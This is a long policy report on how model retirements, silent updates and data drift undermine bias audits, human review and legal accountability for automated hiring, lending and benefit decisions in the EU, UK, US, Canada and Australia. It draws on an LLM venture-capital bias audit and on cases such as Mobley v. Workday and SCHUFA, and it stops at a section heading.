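Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, simulated a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen startups. Each model tested received a short pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to commit. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins. Half the profiles named Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest named a less prestigious university in the same country. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

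The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, exactly a year later, covered the only one of those four models still available by the original route, the successors to all four, and a model from a fifth provider, Anthropic. Five weeks after that, Facchini ran six models on six different pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

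| Model in the first round | What became of it | Notice given | Stated minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | OpenAI still served it in October 2026 but will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None for stable versions |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
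| DeepSeek-V3.1 (on the hosting platform Together AI) | Together AI withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 | Only the removal date is known | 2 to 3 weeks |

A fund that had chosen one of the last three would have needed a new model, or another way to access the old one, within nine months of its audit. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

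GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, so it offered the best test of whether an unchanged name means unchanged behaviour. Facchini measured each preference as a standardised difference, for example:

d = (average amount for elite-university founders − average amount for other founders) / standard deviation of the amounts

The gap between elite and other founders fell from about €17,000 (d = 0.47) in 2025 to about €13,000 (d = 0.37) a year later. In 2025 founders with French names also received more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but this difference disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60 per cent, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79 per cent. The prompts were identical to the byte, so a change in Facchini's wording can't explain these results.

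Chance is harder to rule out, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and the 5,400 calls in each run used only 36 names. When Facchini analysed the results by name, no single change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but a joint test of all nine preferences was significant (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks later helps to show how much the model varies in the short term. For six of the nine preferences, the change over the year was at least twice the change over the five weeks. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore fairly good, but it is weak for any one group. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced it with another model under the same name.

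The successors all kept the preference for elite universities. It appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round. All three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in all four pairs, the successor's overall pattern of preferences differed from that of the model it replaced.

DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new model funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, when its main effect had moved to the decision whether to invest. The old and new models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral were tested a year apart, so Facchini can't separate the effect of the replacement from other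 changes over that year. The cause matters less to a fund that wants to know whether its old audit still applies, because the old figures are wrong either way.

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the providers' and Together AI's public documents, policies and contracts. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would remain stable or that the provider would announce a change. The notice periods appeared in online documentation that the provider can edit at any time. Some changes were still made public. Google, for example, disclosed in a changelog that from 8 October 2026 it would answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer that missed this change could have known about it, so the reply that deployers remain responsible holds here. That reply is less persuasive for smaller changes. OpenAI states in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure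 a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but Facchini found no dates for such changes.

This study has a single author and used one simulated task, and no real fund acted on the answers. The preference for elite universities isn't illegal, and Facchini chose it partly because it was large enough to track. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and was the only person to code the documents, with help from a language model. Anthropic's Claude, one of the audited model families, was also used to draft text and write analysis scripts. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms. None of these limitations affects the retirement dates, which are enough on their own to make a year-old audit unreliable.

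### Why a dated audit expires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Facchini points out that one test result can therefore serve as evidence of compliance for up to a year.

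Suppose an employer had audited a CV-screening tool built on Mistral Large 2411 on 14 September 2025. Mistral retired the model on 31 May 2026, so for the last three and a half months of the year after the audit, the published figures would have described a model Mistral no longer offered. If the old model selected 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.8. If the replacement selects 30 per cent of women and the same share of men, the true ratio is 0.6. For every 2,000 women who apply before the next audit, 200 fewer are selected, and applicants who look up the employer's audit still find a ratio of 0.8.

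More frequent audits would shorten this period but not remove it, since a provider can replace a model the day after any audit. Facchini proposes a new audit whenever the model changes, for instance when a provider announces a retirement or redirects a model's name. This would require providers to announce changes and identify in every response which model produced it. Facchini also proposes auditing a provider's successive models together to find biases that persist from one to the next. That would have caught the preference for elite universities, but it would not give an employer the selection rates of its current model. Neither proposal addresses changes in the applicants, which can alter selection rates while the model stays the same.

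So far New York has had a more basic problem getting employers to comply at all. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to a compliance blog, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, violations are hard to find because the department has little to work from if an employer neither discloses its use of AI nor publishes an audit, and applicants often don't know that a tool screened them.

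### What a decision record must contain

To answer the Tuesday applicant six months later, an employer needs a record from the day of the decision. The employer uses each item in it to settle a different question.

| Item | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model version: the name requested, the name returned, and the date and time | Whether the employer had tested this model |
| Inputs: the CV as the system received it, and the full prompt if the tool uses a language model | Whether a data fault or a change of wording affected the score |
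| Score: the output before any rounding or adjustment | What the model produced, which nobody can check later if the provider has retired it |
| Threshold, with any other rule that the employer applied | Whether the model or the employer's own policy caused the rejection |
| Reviewer's action and reasons: who looked, what they saw, and why they accepted or changed the result | Whether anyone exercised judgement |

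With these items for every applicant, the employer could run Monday's CVs through Tuesday's model and measure how much the scores changed. Without the inputs, it would only know that fewer people were passing, which might equally mean that weaker candidates had applied.

The record of which model version produced an answer is easy to lose. In the first round of the audit, Facchini's software did not store the name of the model that answered each call. Billing records roughly confirmed the calls to the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. The only remaining evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested it. Storing the name may not be enough to detect a change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026, but its preference for elite founders rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88.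 Facchini can't say whether the model had changed or the difference was noise.

Software can generate every item except the reviewer's reasons. Under the Australian guidance *Accountability*, agencies should plan what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning whenever a decision calls for discretion, because people need those records to contest the outcome.

### Whether the supplier can be liable: *Mobley v. Workday*

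A lack of records is also at issue in the most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, as Proskauer's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts. That July, Judge Rita Lin let the amended complaint proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that she distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet because employers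 allegedly delegate part of their traditional role to the tools, which reject some candidates and recommend others. Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever their purpose. She had to assume for this ruling that Mobley's allegations were true, so it establishes that a supplier can be liable in principle but not that Workday is.

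In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age discrimination claims to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint and let claims under California law go ahead even for applicants and jobs outside the state (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). In September the applicants asked her to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether it discriminates, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

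Workday denies discriminating. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the age group. It argues that each customer configures the software differently and that employers make their own decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small blog's summary of the filings, quotes the company as calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

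The lawsuit concerns bias, not a change to the tools after approval. But if Lin's reasoning survives, a supplier whose updated model rejects candidates for an employer could not avoid liability just by saying that it only sold the software. Applicants would still have to prove that the software had assessed them. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It adds that the applicants describe the same rejection or silence at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, applicants can't tell whether a model was involved, and only a record for each application would show whether one was. Experts quoted in a Reuters report, published in French by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, suggest that there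 have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use the software.

### Two public scandals without a supplier's update

A public body that runs its own system can't blame a supplier's update, but it may still go years without answering for its decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are the best-known examples, though model drift doesn't explain either.

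Robodebt used a fixed rule, with no learning model. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government took benefit recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient could receive a demand for repayment. But benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, so the method was wrong from the first day for anyone with uneven earnings. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits had an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

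The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that averaging was not lawful under the existing legislation. It also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. In Bovens's terms, a forum existed and asked questions but did not get honest answers. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, the month it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt had no legal basis.

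The Dutch case involved both a learning model and a rigid rule. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the Dutch tax authority introduced in 2013 to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty, the model included a self-learning algorithm and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty objects to the model's design and secrecy and does not attribute the harm to drift.

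The rule determined how severe the consequences were, because it let the authority demand back a whole year's benefit for even a small mistake by parents, such as failing to document part of their own contribution. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the score, so the model accounts for only part of the harm. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned the following month.

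A civil servant had to review every application that the model flagged as high risk but, according to Amnesty, received no information about why the score was high.

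## The case for human review, and what EU and UK law requires

Supporters of human review want meaningful human involvement, from someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the decision. They would not accept what the Dutch civil servants did as a review. Most of their reasons for wanting human review have little to do with catching a faulty model, and some influenced European law long before lenders used machine learning.

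### Reasons for wanting a person

Some supporters of human review base their case on dignity. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because a person has her own view of what she did and can explain it. A fair procedure lets her do so. Waldron was writing about courts and officials, but the argument also makes sense for lending. If a borrower missed payments while caring for her father, her credit record shows the missed payments but not the reason for them.

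In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add an argument about equality. They think that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A loan officer may one day need a mortgage, but a model can never be in the applicant's position. This argument would hold even if the model made fewer mistakes. It is strongest in criminal justice, their main subject, where a decision can send someone to prison for years.

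Others appeal to the right to be heard. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, expects national authorities to respect the same principle when they apply EU law. Neither rule binds a private lender. But when the European Commission proposed the first EU data protection directive in 1990, it wanted people to take part in decisions that mattered to them, instead of having institutions, private ones included, judge them on their "data shadow" alone.

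A more practical reason is that a person can consider facts missing from the model's data. Suppose the borrower with a score of 25 per cent has just moved from temporary to permanent work, and the lender's data do not yet include the change. If such a move is half as common among people who default as among people who repay, her odds of default fall from 0.333 to 0.167, and her risk falls from 25 to 14.3 per cent. An officer who hears about the job has a good reason to approve her.

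Finally, a reviewer can answer for the decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American campaign group, accepts that human reviewers are biased and make mistakes too. But it argues that people can ask a reviewer for her reasons, and that it is clear who is liable if she gets the decision wrong. It says automated systems, especially those built on generative AI, have neither advantage.

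### If the reviewer cannot see the drift

Suppose the loan officer is conscientious, but nobody has told her that defaults have halved since the lender approved the model. The argument from dignity still holds, because it depends on how she treats the borrower, not on whether the score is right. It fails if she approves whatever the software recommends, however accurate the model is.

The borrower still has a right to be heard, but it is weaker. She can correct a mistake about her income or explain her missed payments, but she can't object that people with a score of 25 per cent now have a risk of about 13 per cent, because neither she nor the officer knows this.

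The officer's knowledge of individual facts remains useful and can even make up for some of the drift by accident, as it did for the borrower with the new job. But it doesn't help everyone. Another applicant has a score of 35 per cent and the same good news about her job. The officer adjusts correctly for the news, arrives at a risk of 21.2 per cent and refuses her. But the score was too high to begin with. Because defaults have halved, her true risk is 19.3 per cent without the news about her job and 10.7 per cent with it.

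Drift weakens the answerability argument for human review the most. The officer can say what she read and why she agreed with the model, but she cannot explain why the lender was still using it. If the lender blames her for the drift, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. To make someone answerable for drift, the lender would have to name a person with the power to withdraw the model.

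There are good reasons to want a reviewer even if she never notices drift, but they don't justify expecting her to protect people from it. That protection depends on reviewers noticing the model's errors, and experiments can test whether they do. The Commission already had doubts in 1992, when it warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

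### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review has two roles under the GDPR and its UK counterpart. Review during a decision determines whether the decision is solely automated, and so whether special rules apply. Where they do, the organisation must also provide human review as a safeguard.

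Article 22 covers a decision only if it rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person overseeing the decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data.

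Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The lender in the running example would probably rely on the contract exception. The test of necessity is strict, though, and the guidelines advise organisations to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Under the guidelines, very large numbers of applications can make automation necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands for one job.

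An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The ICO wrote in a post on auditing AI that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures". If the decision is instead authorised by law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to special categories of data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. A lender that analyses bank transactions may come across such data without looking for it, for instance in payments to a clinic or a union.

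Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a borrower refused by software alone can have a person review her case and can contest the decision. She loses these rights if a conscientious officer refuses her after weighing a score that has drifted, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Yet the officer's involvement doesn't make the drift any more likely to be noticed. The borrower keeps her general rights under the GDPR, including access to her data and correction of errors in it.

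The GDPR comes closest to dealing with drift in Recital 71 of its preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no separate duties.

### When the score is the decision: *SCHUFA*

A lender that buys credit scores can say the credit bureau calculated the number, while the bureau can say the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

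A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

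The Court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection, because the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation.

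The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This matters when a model drifts, because refused borrowers often have no reason to suspect an error.

The ruling set no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank like the one in Kenya, whose final score was 85 per cent bureau score, would probably come close to that description if it operated in the EU, although its separate affordability check might count against that conclusion. The case applies less directly to the borrower in the running example, because her lender built its own model. She could still argue by analogy that an officer who almost always follows the score isn't really deciding.

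*SCHUFA* closes part of the accountability gap between provider and deployer, because a credit agency can no longer avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to its customer. But the Court was deciding who must comply, so it did not need to consider whether the score was still accurate.

### What counts as an explanation: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK could not be relied on to pay.

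The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

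The lender might tell the refused borrower that if her monthly debt payments had been €300 lower, her score would have been 19 per cent and she would have received the loan. This explanation would describe the model accurately and help her decide whether to repay a debt and apply again. But she would not learn from it that the model overestimates everybody's risk, and she might repay a debt early to qualify for a loan that the lender should already have given her.

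An explanation is more useful when the fault is in the data. The 2022 Equifax fault left people's credit reports correct but, according to an anonymous source, corrupted values used to calculate their scores, such as the age of a borrower's oldest account. A borrower entitled to know which data the agency had used could have noticed, for example, an account age of two years where her report showed twelve.

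### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let a lender, for example, rely on the contract exception even where a loan officer could have made the decision instead. A refused borrower would still have had the right to human intervention.

The EU has not adopted that change. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to be missing from an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22. Talks on a final text cannot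 start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies and the proposal could return.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine eligibility for essential public benefits. A lender that builds its own model is normally both provider and deployer.

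Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
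- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The first item comes close to requiring that overseers be able to detect drift. A loan officer who reads one file at a time could hardly do this, but a risk team that compares scores with repayments might. Article 14 allows either arrangement because it doesn't require a person to check each result, except in some uses of biometric identification. The Act is less demanding about automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, which doesn't guarantee that they will resist it.

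Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help to answer the Tuesday job applicant. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, so the Act adds little to that duty for many lenders. The Act's separate rules on accuracy, reassessment after changes and the provider's own monitoring (Articles 15, 43 and 72) are part of the case for monitoring.

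Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a person helped make. The borrower whom the officer refused would therefore have a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision.

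None of this helps a borrower refused today. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in another part of the Omnibus package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because the article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems.

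The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change. If a private lender's exempt model drifts only because its applicants have changed, it would remain exempt because its design is the same.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

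The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions, as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

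The ICO's narrow definition of ADM comes from Article 22A and covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation must also consider how far it used profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics) to reach the decision.

Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. The old exceptions now matter only where a decision relies at least partly on special category data. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. Organisations also can't base a solely automated decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament approved in advance. A lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract,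 but it still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on these safeguards and on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so a future government could change which decisions the rules cover without a new Act of Parliament.

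The ICO proposed tests for that boundary on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when her review can affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

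A person should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed, and neither does a person's work in designing the system. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an HR manager checks data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. In another of its examples, human involvement isn't meaningful because a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer complains.

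A loan officer who does not know that the model has drifted could pass all these tests. They cover what she can do and what she considers, and she may have been trained on the model when it was still accurate. On a stricter reading, she understands the system's limitations only if the lender gives her its recent error rates, but the draft does not list these among the requirements.

A simple rule that a person set in advance may fall outside the UK provisions. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and a computer applies that choice without evaluating anybody. A credit score clearly does evaluate someone. A scheme like Robodebt is harder to classify because it applied a fixed rule but used it to infer undeclared income from people's tax records.

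The draft also distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, which is a review that the person requests after a solely automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises that the reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence. The organisation must respond within one month, or three months if the request is complex.

It should also monitor the results, because frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. This monitoring is the closest the draft safeguards come to detecting drift. Suppose 120 refused borrowers ask for a review, and officers normally reverse 10 per cent of the refusals they review, or 12. If the officers notice that refused borrowers look safer than their scores imply and reverse 24, chance is unlikely to explain the increase, since it would typically move the total by only about three. But if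 they trust the scores as much as before, they will still reverse about 12, however far the model has drifted.

The tests are still in draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. Mondaq had reported that the final guidance was due in the summer, but it had apparently not appeared by early November. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance. Mondaq expected the code to take effect in 2027, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 9 November.

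### Decision support that decides

The ICO has evidence that organisations misjudge whether their human review is enough to stop a decision counting as solely automated. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated tools for tasks such as scoring CVs and assessing recorded interviews. Many employers described the tools as decision support. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

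The problem was most noticeable when employers rejected people. In one example in the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take an automated assessment. Reviewing 10,000 results for ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. The employer bought the tool to avoid that work, so it has a strong incentive to read only the applications the tool recommends, which would leave the rejected applicants without any human review.

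Because these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the legal safeguards in place or told candidates enough about them. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good basis for improvement. The employers volunteered, and the ICO looked at their procedures rather than at what happened to candidates, so the findings can't establish how common the problem is or how many people it harmed. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

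EPIC thinks the scope of the rules is at fault. In its consultation response, it objected that they leave a "massive loophole", because a person could press a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. The draft addresses the crudest version of this, since just pressing a button would fail almost every test. In the hiring example, the manager who saw only a score of 61 before signing the rejection would not count as a meaningful reviewer.

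EPIC's objection is stronger as a point about enforcement. The organisation itself decides whether its reviewers pass the tests, and if it decides wrongly, the applicant isn't told that she can contest the decision. The tests also don't address the case of a conscientious officer who relies on a score that has drifted, because the officer's involvement is real and so the rules don't apply to the decision. Extending the safeguards to every significant decision that relies on a score would solve both problems, but it would require more reviews. EPIC also thinks the ICO underestimates how hard it is for people to contest a decision. They must gather evidence and wait for a reply, and by then the employer may have given the job to someone else.

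### What the refused borrower can demand

If software refused a loan to the woman whose true risk was 12.9 per cent, she would have similar rights in the EU and the UK. She could ask for an explanation, give her side, have a person review the refusal and contest it. In the UK, the ICO suggests that a refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified.

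If an officer refused her after a meaningful review, she doesn't have these specific rights under either the GDPR or the UK articles. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap for consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, national laws must let borrowers request an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if an officer took part. EU directives no longer bind the UK, so a British borrower can't rely on the revised directive.

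Whether an explanation would reveal the drift depends on its cause.

| What has changed | What the explanation would contain | Could she tell? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault corrupts an input, as reportedly happened at Equifax | The wrong value, if the lender lists the data exactly as the model received them | Yes, by comparing it with her own records |
| A supplier replaces the model | The factors that matter in the new model | Only if it names the version and she has an earlier result to compare |
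| Defaults halve, but the features typical of defaulters stay the same (label shift) | An accurate account of her data, her score and the threshold | No |
| A feature no longer means what it did (concept drift) | The feature and its effect on her score | Rarely, if she knows why it has become misleading |

The human review has the same weakness. The reviewer can confirm that the lender recorded her income correctly, that the model produced 25 per cent and that the limit is 20 per cent, but the refusal is still wrong.

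The lender's own accounts contain a figure that would reveal the label shift. By the same calculation that turned a score of 25 per cent into a risk of 12.9 per cent, borrowers accepted with a score of 18 per cent would now be defaulting at a rate of about 9 per cent. Neither EU nor UK law clearly entitles her to that figure, because it is about other borrowers. If only the refused group had changed, even the lender would have no such figure.

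Data protection authorities in the EU and the UK can require an organisation to hand over information for an investigation, including default rates for each range of scores. The borrower can't demand these figures herself, but she can complain to an authority that can, which brings in a forum in Bovens's sense. But the authority has to think of asking for the figures, and her complaint would give it little reason to, since her refusal alone is such weak evidence of drift.

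## Human review rules in the United States, Canada and Australia

Outside Europe, several governments have written tests for human review, and some have added duties that begin when a model changes. California has privacy regulations on automated decisions by businesses, and its statute SB 947 covers disciplining and dismissing workers. Colorado's SB 26-189 covers lending, hiring, housing and other important decisions. The US federal memorandum M-25-21 and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bind only government bodies. Australia's new duty applies to federal agencies and most larger businesses but concerns only their privacy policies.

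| Rule | Who reviews, and when | Reviewer's information and power | Duty when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | A person before the decision, if the business wants to stay outside the rules; in some cases a person on appeal | Must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision | The business updates its risk assessment within 45 days of a material change |
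| California SB 947 | A person, when an employer "primarily relies" on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Investigates independently and looks for evidence that supports the decision | The reviewer must corroborate each decision, whether or not the model has changed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A person the deployer names, after an adverse outcome, if the consumer asks and review is commercially reasonable | Sees primary evidence, the system's limitations and the main factors; can override the decision | The developer tells deployers about material updates |
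| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Human oversight suited to the use, and a human review after a harmful decision "when appropriate" | Operators need training to interpret the output; the memorandum lists no specific powers for reviewers | The agency monitors for changes in the system, its context and its data, and reassesses after significant ones |
| Canada's directive | An official makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | The official must be able to decide differently from the system | The department monitors outcomes on a schedule and updates its impact assessment |
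| Australia's disclosure duty | Nobody | None | The organisation keeps its privacy policy up to date |

Only the two sets of rules for governments clearly require someone to check for drift caused by a change in the population. In the lender's case, defaults halved among applicants without any change by the lender or update from a supplier. California's and Colorado's rules would not clearly require the lender to check for such a shift.

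### California's way out of the rules

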